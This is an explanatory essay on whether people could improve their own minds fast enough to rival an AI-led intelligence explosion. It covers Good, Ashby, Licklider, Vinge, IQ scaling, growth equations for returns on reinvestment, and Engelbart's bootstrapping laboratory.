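# Human intelligence explosion: could people improve their own minds fast enough to be an alternative to an AI-led takeoff?

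## What is a human intelligence explosion?

A human intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which people raise their own intelligence, use the gains to raise it further, and so on, with each round at least as large or as fast as the one before. It is a variant of the better-known idea of an AI-led takeoff, in which AI systems take over AI research and machine capability quickly climbs past the human level. Some people who fear an AI-led takeoff would rather make humans smarter, or at least do that first. In the blog post *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025), who works on human intelligence amplification, expects this work to lower the risk that artificial general intelligence (a machine able to do the full range of human mental work) poses to human survival. But tsvibt asks for counterarguments and doesn't rule out giving the work up.

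Proposals of this kind tend to combine claims that need separate evidence. Few would dispute the modest claim that some method can make people somewhat more able. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists nutrition among the interventions that already bring modest gains. A bolder claim is that some method can make people far more able. According to the same summary, genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

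In a human intelligence explosion, gains in intelligence would feed on themselves. Smarter people would be better at making people smarter, by enough and soon enough that each gain was at least as large as the last or came at least as quickly. Small gains would be enough if they kept coming at shorter and shorter intervals. A one-time gain would not be an explosion, however large it was. Suppose a clinic could give every child in a country a mind like Newton's, but nobody ever found a way to go further. The country would probably do remarkable science, but its intelligence would have risen once and then stopped rising.

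Advocates distinguish weak amplification, a small but real gain in intelligence, from strong amplification, which makes people at least as able as the rarest geniuses. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* argues against starting with the weak kind. It says the hard part is having good reason to think that a method raises general intelligence at all, and that anyone who has that probably has a method they can develop into a strong one. This argument is speculative, and nutrition looks like a counterexample, because a better diet helps a malnourished child but the gains stop once the child is well fed. No one has measured strong amplification, and *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares the candidate methods using numbers it labels as made up.

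It also matters whether a gain remains without the tool that produced it. Enhancement here means a lasting increase in a person's mental abilities, by any means. Augmentation means an increase while the person is using a tool, whether or not it lasts. A chess player who consults a strong program has augmentation, and she also has enhancement if she still plays better than before once she stops using it.

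### Good's argument, with people in place of machines

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The rest takes a few lines:

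1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and better ones than itself.
3. Those machines, as better designers, could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first such machine would then be the last invention people ever need to make, Good wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument is short because it starts with a machine already better than every human engineer and assumes that each design problem isn't so much harder than the last that it cancels out the designer's advantage.

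The definition still works if "person" replaces "machine", since one can imagine somebody who far surpasses everyone else at every intellectual activity. Step 1 is the first problem. Machine design is an established profession, so a brilliant newcomer inherits drawings, factories and many working techniques. Nobody designs people, and a brilliant newcomer to improving minds would have schools, some medicine, and no blueprint for the brain. Even someone far better at this than everyone else might not achieve much, because nobody can yet do it very well.

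The later steps are slower as well. A machine can build its successor as a separate object, test it, scrap it if it fails and copy it if it works. A person improving her own mind has to test each change on herself, and she can't undo it if it goes badly. She also can't copy what she has learned into a colleague, who will have to learn it too. If she works on the next generation instead, she has to wait about twenty years to find out whether they are good at making the next round of improvements.

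Good had considered people three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He first sketched a machine route, which would start with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, reach that of a baby at many times the expense, and then, for a little more money, produce "the baby Newton". Its makers would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He guessed the date would be 1978. Good thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If it did have one, he wrote, the main hope of an "explosive" development in the sciences and arts would lie in specially bred men and women, who might then find a way through the ceiling.

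Good used "explosive" to mean only far faster than any science had ever moved. The geniuses bred in his scenario would also work on machines rather than on breeding better geniuses. If they succeeded, the result would be an AI-led takeoff with a human first stage. The same could happen with any programme to amplify human intelligence if its graduates go into AI research.

### From Ashby's amplifier to an internet forum

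W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), thought breeding was the wrong way to raise intelligence. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) printed a graph of adult IQ scores and pointed out that few people score above 150 and nobody above 200. The Romans could have tried to breed stronger slaves for jobs that needed great strength, but they would have gained little, and engines later solved the problem. A workman supplies about a tenth of a horsepower himself but can use a thousand. Ashby wrote that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would let someone bring "an I.Q of a million" to a problem.

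His mechanism depends on the view that the hard part of intelligence is selecting the right answer. Producing ideas is easy, since a doodling child or a noisy vacuum tube will produce any equation, given time. Selection can be amplified by doing it in two stages. For example, a man who knows two plumbers and picks one makes a one-bit choice. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. Similarly, a designer can specify what would count as a solution to an economic problem and have a machine try possibilities at random until one qualifies.

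The search is practical if the machine can settle each component of a problem separately. A problem with a thousand components and a hundred settings for each would then need at most 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one a second. If the machine had to test the components in combination, there would be 100<sup>1000</sup> possibilities and the search would never end. Ashby believed that social and economic problems can often be divided into parts that can be solved separately, but admitted that nobody had looked into it properly. Even if he was right, his amplifier is a tool. Using it doesn't make its owner any cleverer, and its design has no step that uses the answers to build a better amplifier.

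J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, wanted people and computers to think together, in close contact and in real time. In 1957 he tried to record how he spent his working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent hours on calculations to make six experimenters' results comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he therefore proposed a division of labour in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers search, calculate, plot and simulate.

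Even if computers did the whole 85 per cent instantly, the same thinking would still take 15 per cent of the time, so this arrangement offers at most a one-time speed-up of a little under seven. The 85 per cent figure comes from Licklider's observations of himself, a sample he admitted was inadequate. He conceded that machines would dominate in the distant future, and hoped for a productive period of symbiosis before then, not a way to avoid it. He thought this period might last fifteen years, though he allowed that it "may be 10 or 500". Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposal to augment human intellect with computers belongs to the same line of thought. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen credit the proposal with many of the key ideas of modern computing.

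Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the amplification of human intelligence to the idea of a runaway intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that once something more intelligent than people drives progress, it will create still more intelligent things, and do so faster. He wrote that he would be surprised if this began before 2005 or after 2030. It could happen through AI or through what he called intelligence amplification, which would use computer networks and interfaces. He thought amplification was very likely much easier, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in people, while builders of AI must first work out what a mind is and then make one.

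Vinge's suggested projects included chess tournaments open to human–computer teams, software that combined a machine's graphics with an artist's eye, and decision aids that took guidance from the user as well as giving it. He expected the Internet, as a combined human and machine tool, to progress fastest. He did not want less AI research. (His distinction between "weak" and "strong" superhumanity is different from the one between weak and strong amplification. By weak superhumanity he meant a human-level mind running very fast, and by strong superhumanity a better kind of mind.) People do start with a working mind, which supports his case for the easier road, but nobody knows how to rewrite that mind, and most of his projects improve the equipment around it.

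Members of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, later discussed whether a person could get better at getting better without the equipment, in repeated cycles, and how far this could go. The member who raised the question suggested starting with willpower, perhaps by setting up an external routine to keep one going. A sceptic replied that self-improvement can continue forever and still approach a limit. For example, if the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the one before, the total never exceeds 20. The sceptic also thought that small adjustments could improve the brain little further, so large gains would have to wait for something like a brain implant, and that improvement over generations could go further but would be too slow to compete with AI.

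Another member saw no evidence that anyone had ever come near the brain's limits, and expected a person who trained for 20 hours a week to pick up new outside aids before reaching those limits. Someone else said that the more mathematics they learned, the faster they learned more, though they were still a beginner and thought it might not last. These comments aren't data, but they show that people who take the idea seriously disagree about how soon the returns shrink and whether new tools arrive in time to restore them.

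### What an IQ measures

Any claim that people have become more intelligent needs a measure, and the usual one is IQ. An IQ test consists of many short problems of different kinds, such as defining words, continuing number series and repeating digits backwards. The publisher tries the test on a large sample and sets the scale so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread, is 15 points. Someone who scores 115 therefore does better than about 84 per cent of people of the same age.

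People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, *g*. Statistically, *g* is the single dimension that best accounts for the correlations between the tests. Researchers still dispute its basis in the brain. IQ is an estimate of *g*. A method that raised someone's score only on number-series problems would not raise their general intelligence.

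Scores a long way from the average are very rare. If they follow the bell curve exactly, the figures come out like this:

| Distance above average | IQ | How rare | Expected number among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 SD | 130 | 1 in 44 | about 180 million |
| +4 SD | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | about 250,000 |
| +7 SD | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | 0.01 |

By the usual estimates, somewhat over 100 billion people have ever been born, so the curve predicts that nobody has yet lived at +7 SD. No one can check this. A sample of 2,000 people, scored to set the scale, would most likely contain nobody at +4 SD, so adding seven SDs extends the scale well beyond the data behind it. Ashby's arithmetic also fails, because an IQ gives a person's place among other people and can't be multiplied by ten thousand the way a count of units such as horsepower can. For the same reason, the right-hand side of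 his graph is empty partly because of how the scale works, which makes it poor evidence that human ability has a fixed upper bound.

IQ tests leave out much of what matters to discovery, including knowledge, persistence, judgment about which problems are worth working on, and the ability to work with others. They also test people alone and without tools. Vinge estimated in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence, but that would mostly show the limits of the tests. No IQ test measures skill at improving minds, the ability an explosion would have to raise.

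### Transfer, and the routes on offer

Someone who practises multiplying two-digit numbers in her head for a winter will get faster at it, and probably at multiplying three-digit numbers too. This is near transfer, a gain on tasks similar to the ones practised. If she also got better at finding flaws in legal arguments, that would be far transfer, a gain on tasks unlike the ones practised. Learning mathematics can make more mathematics easier to learn, which is a kind of compounding, but the gains stay within one subject. Learning could drive an intelligence explosion only if the gains extended to research on improving minds, which isn't much like the exercises people practise.

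People have proposed five broad routes:

- **Learning:** people practise, study and train their own reasoning, with nothing added to the brain from outside.
- **Machine teaching:** software instructs a person and adapts to her, with the aim that she keeps the ability after the lesson ends.
- **External tools:** notation, search engines and AI assistants extend what she can do while she is using them.
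- **Implants:** a brain–computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both, and might let person and machine exchange information faster than speech or typing allows.
- **Biology:** drugs, gene editing and the selection of embryos act on the brain or its development, though reproductive genetics, as *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification* concedes while favouring it, can benefit only future children and is harder to iterate on than engineering.

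## When would self-improvement speed up, and when would it fade?

In the LessWrong sceptic's example, the gains start at 10 units and halve each round, so they can never total more than 20. More generally, if each gain is k times the previous one and k is below 1, the total approaches 10/(1 − k), which is 100 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. When k is exactly 1, every round adds another 10 units, which barely counts as an explosion, and when k is above 1, each gain is bigger than the last.

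| Return per round (k) | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 65 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 33 | 159 | no limit |

After three rounds, a person whose gains will stall at 100 units has gained 27, and a person whose gains will never stall has gained 33. An IQ test has a margin of error of several points, so early results would do little to show whose gains will stall.

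The number k is the return on reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement results when someone uses one improvement to work on the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks the dispute about AI-led takeoff depends on it. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) calls it "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and borrows the letter k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the first working nuclear pile, at Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It exceeded 1 only because a few neutrons emerge late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster, because each round would have been shorter.

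Returns can also be so poor that reinvestment is pointless. In what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", gains rise only with the logarithm of effort. If a million hours of thought produced a gain of 6, adding that 6 to the million and trying again would produce a gain of about 6.000003. In his sketch of such a future, people try genetic engineering, drugs, brain–computer interfaces and even cloning Einstein, but find that most of what makes a mind exceptional can't be reproduced or isn't worth the cost. Yudkowsky doesn't forecast this himself, but nobody has measured k for minds of any kind.

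### The growth equation

Improvement needn't come in separate rounds. Economists usually describe continuous feedback with an equation of this form:

dI/dt = c·I<sup>p</sup>

In the equation dI/dt = cI^p, I is intelligence, dI/dt is the speed at which it rises, c sets the overall pace, and p sets how much being smarter helps with getting smarter still. Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that if p is below 1, intelligence grows more slowly than an exponential. If p is exactly 1, it grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If p is above 1, the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

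Someone who starts at 1 and at first improves at a rate of 2 per cent a year will reach 2.2 after 49 years if p is a half, 2.7 if p is 1, and 50 if p is 2. If p is 2, the figure becomes infinite a year later.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. The equation will stop fitting before then, as it did for world population. A famous model from 1960 implied an infinite population by 2026, but the projections the philosopher David Thorstad cites level off at around 11 billion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad also notes that most writers on the intelligence explosion mean growth that is faster than exponential. Exponential growth of 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold increase.

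The series halts at 100 when k is 0.9, but growth in the equation never halts when p is below 1. It only shrinks relative to the level already reached. Ord regards this as a by-product of the simple formula. Modeling a ceiling requires subtracting a second term that starts out tiny and catches up with the first as intelligence rises. The human brain presumably has some ceiling, given the size of the skull and the energy it can draw, but no one knows how far above today's people that ceiling is.

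The choice of scale is a further difficulty. Ord points out that a quantity that grows exponentially on one measure grows linearly on the logarithm of that measure, and that both measures may be natural. For example, a steady rise in chess rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. IQ is a worse scale because it is a ranking, so nobody can work out p from it. The time someone needs for a fixed task would be a better measure, because it makes sense to talk about halving or doubling hours.

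### The proportionality thesis

Good's argument needs the returns to hold up round after round. They would if an increase in intelligence always brought a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls the proportionality thesis in *The Singularity*. A designer 10 per cent better than the last one could then make a successor 10 per cent better again. Chalmers suspects the true return is higher. He argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance.

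Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, objected that ever-smaller steps can add up to a finite total, as they do in the series when k is below 1. Chalmers answered in a 2012 reply, also titled *The Singularity*, that his argument stipulates a minimum size for every step. This answers the mathematical objection, but Chalmers accepts that one can still ask whether there will always be another step of that size.

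The writer Ted Chiang raises the same doubt about people improving people in his 2021 essay *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*. He imagines that raising anyone's intelligence takes an IQ of at least 300, which perhaps nobody has today. A person with an IQ of 300 might still only be able to raise others to 200. Doing that for everyone around her would be an amazing achievement, but none of the people she helped could improve anyone else. The example is invented, so it doesn't prove anything about real returns, but it does show that an explosion requires the people she improves to be able to improve others in turn, however intelligent she is herself.

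Thorstad has two objections to the Turing example. It comes from a single moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. It also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being better at designing computers. The second objection seems especially serious for improving human minds, since it isn't obvious that a researcher who was 10 per cent cleverer would find a way to improve them 10 per cent sooner.

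Chiang also quotes a saying credited to the IBM engineer Emerson Pugh, that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. This would prevent self-improvement only if people had to understand a thing to improve it, but farmers bred better dairy cows long before anyone knew about DNA. Chalmers similarly argues in his reply that building a better mind doesn't require complete self-knowledge, because methods such as artificial evolution could find one by trial and error.

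### A fixed brain with better tools

People who hope for an intelligence explosion through computers and learning mostly propose to improve everything around the brain and leave the brain itself as it is. Whether that can work depends on how a brain and its tools combine.

Consider an engineer who spends half of each hour deciding what to test and the other half running tests on a machine. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the tests take 3 minutes instead of 30, the whole job takes 33 minutes instead of 60, and she gets 1.82 times as much done. If the tests became instantaneous she would still need her half-hour of deciding, so she can never do more than twice as much. Economists call inputs like these complements. With B for the quality of the brain, T for the quality of the tools and Y for output, the formula is

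Y = 1/(0.5/B + 0.5/T)

and B stays at 1. Licklider's 85 per cent works in the same way, with a ceiling of just under seven in place of two, and Thorstad makes the same point about software: if nine-tenths of a program's steps can run faster and the rest can't, the whole can run at most ten times as fast.

Now suppose that the machine can take over some of the deciding too. The inputs are then substitutes, and a formula for that case is

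Y = (0.5√B + 0.5√T)²

| Quality of tools (T), with B = 1 | Output if complements | Output if substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 266 |

The difference between the two cases grows if the engineer uses her output to build better tools. In the complements case, she never gets more than twice as much done, so her tools can't improve at more than twice their initial rate unless improvements become easier to find as the tools get better. With substitutes, every better tool speeds up work on the next, and the process can compound.

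Most of that growth would happen without a human brain, which is a problem for a human intelligence explosion. When T is 100, the second formula gives a total output of 30, of which 25 would remain with no brain at all. *Can Intelligence Explode?*, by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012), reaches the same conclusion without the formula. It argues that a human brain has a limited capacity even when it is wired directly to a computer. Adding artificial parts to a brain might produce an explosion, but it would happen in those parts, and the biological brain would eventually be superfluous. So a programme that improves only the tools seems to face a ceiling if tools and brains are complements, and to lead to something very close to an AI-led takeoff if they are substitutes.

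Whether it is better to improve brains or tools also depends on whether the inputs are complements or substitutes. Starting from T = 10, a 10 per cent better brain raises output by 9 per cent if the inputs are complements, while doubling the quality of the tools raises it by only 5 per cent. If they are substitutes, the better brain raises output by about 2 per cent and the better tools by 73 per cent. Someone who thinks human judgment is the bottleneck therefore has a good reason to favour enhancement over augmentation.

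It should be possible to test which case holds for a given kind of work. One test is to give the same people tools that are ten times better, then ten times better again, and see whether their output levels off. A subtler test is to compare people of different ability. With basic tools (T = 1), someone whose B is 20 per cent higher than her colleague's gets 9 or 10 per cent more done under either formula. With tools a hundred times better, her lead grows to 20 per cent if brains and tools are complements and falls below 2 per cent if they are substitutes. The answer may well differ between jobs, and it could change once a machine can do a part that used to need a person.

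Spending is a third kind of evidence, and economists have used it to study AI research, whose two inputs are researchers and computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected estimates of staff, wages and computing for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a firm that can replace researchers with computing will buy much more computing per researcher. Whitfill and Wu measured this response with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

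Their first estimate was 2.58, which implies strong substitutes. When they replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a firm could run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements. Chips had become cheaper, but each experiment had become more expensive because the models had grown. Both estimates rely on 27 observations and a guess that every firm used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

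The problem of what to count also applies to people and their tools, though neither number does. A search engine that returns a thousand times more pages may not answer a thousand times more questions, so the same data could make it look like a substitute for thinking or a complement to it, depending on the measure.

Another of Whitfill and Wu's results carries over. They find that if thinking and computing are complements, more thinking can set off an explosion only when each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of ordinary human researchers would then be enough for an explosion without any enhancement, and we would presumably have seen one already.

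### Do people already improve themselves?

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) claims that people "do not recursively self-improve in a strong sense". He grants that they learn, practise and make discoveries that help with further discoveries, but argues that they do so with a brain that nobody has rewritten and that is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. In his 2013 paper he adds that agriculture, science and computers brought compounding gains, but nobody could use those gains to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms. An AI could use its gains to make such improvements to itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than ours.

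This seems right as a description of people. Learning changes the connections between neurons, but people have never chosen how many neurons to have or what rules govern those changes. In the last section's formulas, people have raised T enormously and left B at 1.

Unchanged brains can produce accelerating growth, and already have. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population rose roughly in line with the population itself, and he modelled this as hyperbolic growth, the kind with p above 1. Ord cites the result as a forerunner of today's models of AI. The usual interpretation is that more people had more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. The feedback depended on the number of minds, not their quality, and it ended when richer societies began to have fewer children.

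People have also made large gains without better brains. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), a response to an AI researcher who doubts that an explosion will happen, imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to somebody in 1517. They wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. People have made all the progress since then with the brain they had in 1517. The reply also describes a similar but much larger gap between humans and chimpanzees, which have smaller brains. A chimpanzee couldn't use the design even after years of instruction, so the brain clearly matters too. But the comparison doesn't show how much a modest improvement to a human brain would help.

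One reason a fixed brain can go so far emerges from an argument meant for machines. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, lists four ways in which a reasoner could get better at prediction:

- **Accuracy:** it can do the calculations more exactly, until they are perfect.
- **Speed:** it can do them faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **Starting assumptions:** better ones would help, but it can't reason its way to them without evidence.
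- **Data:** it can collect more and better data, and this has no known bound.

Sebastian Benthall concludes that an AI can't get far just by rewriting itself. His reasons also largely explain why people could get far without rewriting themselves, since telescopes, microscopes and experiments gave the same minds better data. His argument is less convincing as a proof that redesign is useless, because a designer can give a new mind better hardware and better starting assumptions than her own.

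IQ scores have also risen by about three points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that this and cultural progress would eventually give people superhuman intelligence without AI. Chalmers replied that three points a decade is 90 points in 300 years, far short of the gap he had in mind, which was as large as that between the cleverest human and a mouse. The rise is also steady rather than accelerating, and a feedback process would need each decade's gain to help cause the next.

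Childhood development may be an exception to Yudkowsky's rule. The forum post *AI self-improvement is possible* suggests that genius arises when development amplifies small inherited advantages, as the brain's early systems build higher-level ones "or perhaps recursively self-improve". If so, every child goes through something like strong self-improvement once, without steering it, and then it stops. The post also claims that returns don't seem to diminish around the human level. That would be good news for enhancement, since a small change made early enough might have a large effect. But this account of genius is a hypothesis, and other explanations, such as a better inherited architecture, fit the same observation.

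Even if someone learned to rewrite the brain, the size of k would still be unknown. The first rewrite might add 10 IQ points and the second only one, because the easy changes would already have been made.

### Harder problems and longer rounds

Thorstad expects this sort of fading mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, drug companies won more than forty US regulatory approvals for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they won fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving only because firms put in vastly more people and money.

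Thorstad argues that smarter researchers would face the same shortage of easy discoveries, because the difficulty belongs to the problem and not to whoever works on it. That is probably too strong as an objection to amplification, since smarter researchers may still make more of the discoveries that remain. But k depends on which changes faster, their ability or the difficulty of the next discovery. The drug figures are also a concern for enhancement itself, because several proposed methods are drugs or would need the same kind of trials. Thorstad allows that research can still go a short way beyond current knowledge despite falling productivity. He is objecting to claims of growth over many orders of magnitude, so the objection largely doesn't apply to a one-time amplification of human intelligence.

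He is less convincing when he argues that exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in performance. One of his examples is chess, but Ord notes that a linear gain in chess rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning.

In Benthall's model, if the effort a mind can put into self-improvement grows with its intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence rises exponentially. If the difficulty also grows in proportion to intelligence, intelligence rises only at a constant rate, because someone twice as able who faces problems twice as hard improves no faster than before. Benthall concludes that the argument for an explosion depends on difficulty rising more slowly than this, but doesn't claim to know whether it does.

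Recent models of AI have a way around rising difficulty that people mostly lack. They start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones, in which progress depends on the number of researchers as well as on the stock of ideas:

dA/dt = δ·L<sup>λ</sup>·A<sup>1−β</sup>

A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. β is above zero and measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than an exponential. But in a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, which Ord summarises, A is the efficiency of AI software that can do the research itself. Doubling that efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run on the same chips, so L rises along with A, and the exponent on A rises from 1 − β to 1 − β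 + λ. If β were 0.5 and λ were 0.8, the exponent would rise from 0.5, where growth fades, to 1.3, where it explodes.

A better theory of learning doesn't double the number of learning theorists, so for people the extra λ would have to come from greater ability. If an advance in enhancement made every researcher twice as productive, that would count as doubling the staff. This is the proportionality thesis again, and it's the strongest case for changing the brain as well as the tools. Ord remarks that the AI model describes an explosion of labour, not intelligence, so it doesn't show that smarter minds, human or artificial, would bring such a return.

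Ord's own contribution is about the length of each round of improvement, which he calls the generation time. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double their own speed in two years, double it again in one year, then in six months, and would reach infinite speed after four years. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes the same time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain per round. The proof also applies to people, because it doesn't depend on what is being improved. Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI developers can bring their own generation times arbitrarily close to zero, and the minimum length of a human round is much longer.

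If the first gain is 10 units and k is 1.1, a method that needs a new generation of children every twenty years completes five rounds in a century and gains 61 units. A method with one-year rounds would gain about 1.4 million units in the same time, though in practice it would reach some limit long before that. Shorter rounds are the main advantage of learning and tools over biology, if they can reach the same k. That is very uncertain, and a few good rounds wouldn't settle the question, because Ord also shows that returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. They would still be some evidence, which few people have deliberately tried to produce. Engelbart's laboratory is the obvious test case.

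## Has a group ever bootstrapped itself with better tools?

Douglas Engelbart's programme is probably the closest anyone has come to trying. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, advised researchers to pursue the quickest gains in human effectiveness first, then use them to achieve the next ones. He wanted to start with computer programmers, who could immediately use any improvement to build the next set of tools. He doubted that intelligence was what held most people back, and he saw no reason why intellectual effectiveness shouldn't improve as much as personal travel had since the horse and the sailing boat (a jet airliner in 1962 flew about fifty times as fast as a horse trots).

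### A person and her tools as one system

Engelbart studied people together with four things that help them think by extending their basic abilities: artefacts such as pencils and computers, a language that supplies concepts and symbols, methods for organising their work, and training in using the other three. He called the combination the H-LAM/T system, for Human using Language, Artefacts and Methodology in which he is Trained.

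The parts depend on one another, so even a small change in one can let people reorganise the others. Engelbart's main example was an imaginary writing machine, a fast typewriter with a stylus that could copy any line the machine had already typed. Copying would save some typing, but he thought new habits would matter more. If redrafting takes almost no effort, a writer can write down her thoughts in any order and sort them out later. She can then follow more complicated trains of thought, which makes it worth keeping more elaborate files, and those files make still more elaborate procedures practical.

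To test the idea, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick, because making a tool worse was simpler than making one better. Writing with it was slow and imprecise, he had to write larger if he wanted to hurry, and copying out a passage twice tired his hand and arm. He then asked how a civilisation would have developed if its handiest pencil had been as heavy as a brick. He expected that its merchants and officials would have kept very different records, and that the effort would have discouraged people from long calculations and carefully reasoned arguments.

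The demonstration shows only slow, untidy handwriting. The rest is a thought experiment, though a plausible one. It's also better evidence about the effects of worse tools than of better ones, since a brick could severely slow a writer who would gain very little from swapping a good pencil for a perfect one. In the last section's formula for inputs that are complements, tools ten times worse divide a person's output by 5.5, while tools ten times better multiply it by only 1.8.

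Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplifier" because he wasn't trying to raise anyone's native intelligence. He later accepted it, taking the amplified intelligence to belong to the whole system of person and tools. This is mostly augmentation, but a person who loses the computer still keeps whatever language, methods and training she has absorbed.

### Improving how people improve

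Engelbart ran his laboratory on a rule he called bootstrapping, which required the people who built the system to use it for their daily work. If a new text editor made the programmers faster, they could write the next editor faster. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he summed up his method in 1968 by saying that the team built things and tried them, moved in whichever direction gave the steepest gains, and was willing to redesign its working habits as well as its equipment.

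Later in his career, Engelbart divided an organisation's work into three levels, A, B and C. In a bicycle factory, level A is building bicycles. At level B, engineers improve the assembly line to build bicycles faster. At level C, the engineers get better at improving assembly lines, perhaps by finding a way to test a change in a day instead of a month. A gain at level B speeds up bicycle-making once, while a gain at level C speeds up every later improvement to the line. A gain at level C could also feed an explosion if it made the next gain at that level easier to find. Engelbart's team could work on all three levels at once because it built tools for intellectual work, and building them was itself intellectual work.

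By 1968 the team had a working system, which Engelbart demonstrated to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He showed them interactive text, hypertext, email, video conferencing and the first computer mouse shown in public. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed, according to Robin Hanson's blog post *Friendly Teams*.

Opinions differ on whether the bootstrapping worked. The Institute, which promotes Engelbart's ideas, claims that perhaps no other laboratory has produced as much breakthrough innovation. Hanson, looking back after forty years, thinks the tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. Neither offers a measurement, such as how long the team took to write comparable software in 1964 and in 1968. The demonstration shows that the team was very inventive, but gifted engineers might have produced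 the same inventions even if each round of tools hadn't helped them build the next. Because the money ran out after about ten years, nobody knows whether the gains would have continued.

People's habits probably slowed progress too. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Advancing on the Co-Evolution Frontier*, human practices adapt much more slowly than tools and account for most of the difficulty of raising a group's abilities. For example, Engelbart's team expected computer users to learn a one-handed keyboard that required pressing several keys at once. Users elsewhere adopted his mouse, which takes a few minutes to learn, but kept typing with two hands.

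### Why didn't Engelbart's team pull ahead of the world?

Hanson brought up Engelbart in a dispute with Yudkowsky about AI. In blog posts from 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), they argued over whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else. They called such a takeoff "foom".

Hanson began with ordinary tools, which people can use to improve other tools. Several tools can even help improve one another in a circle. If the circle is short and the help is strong, they all improve together for a while. Such bursts usually end quickly, and Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

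Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to spend millions pushing a set of tools through such a burst. It would keep its main improvements to itself and focus on making its own toolmakers more productive. Eventually its costs would be so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. He asked what could convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

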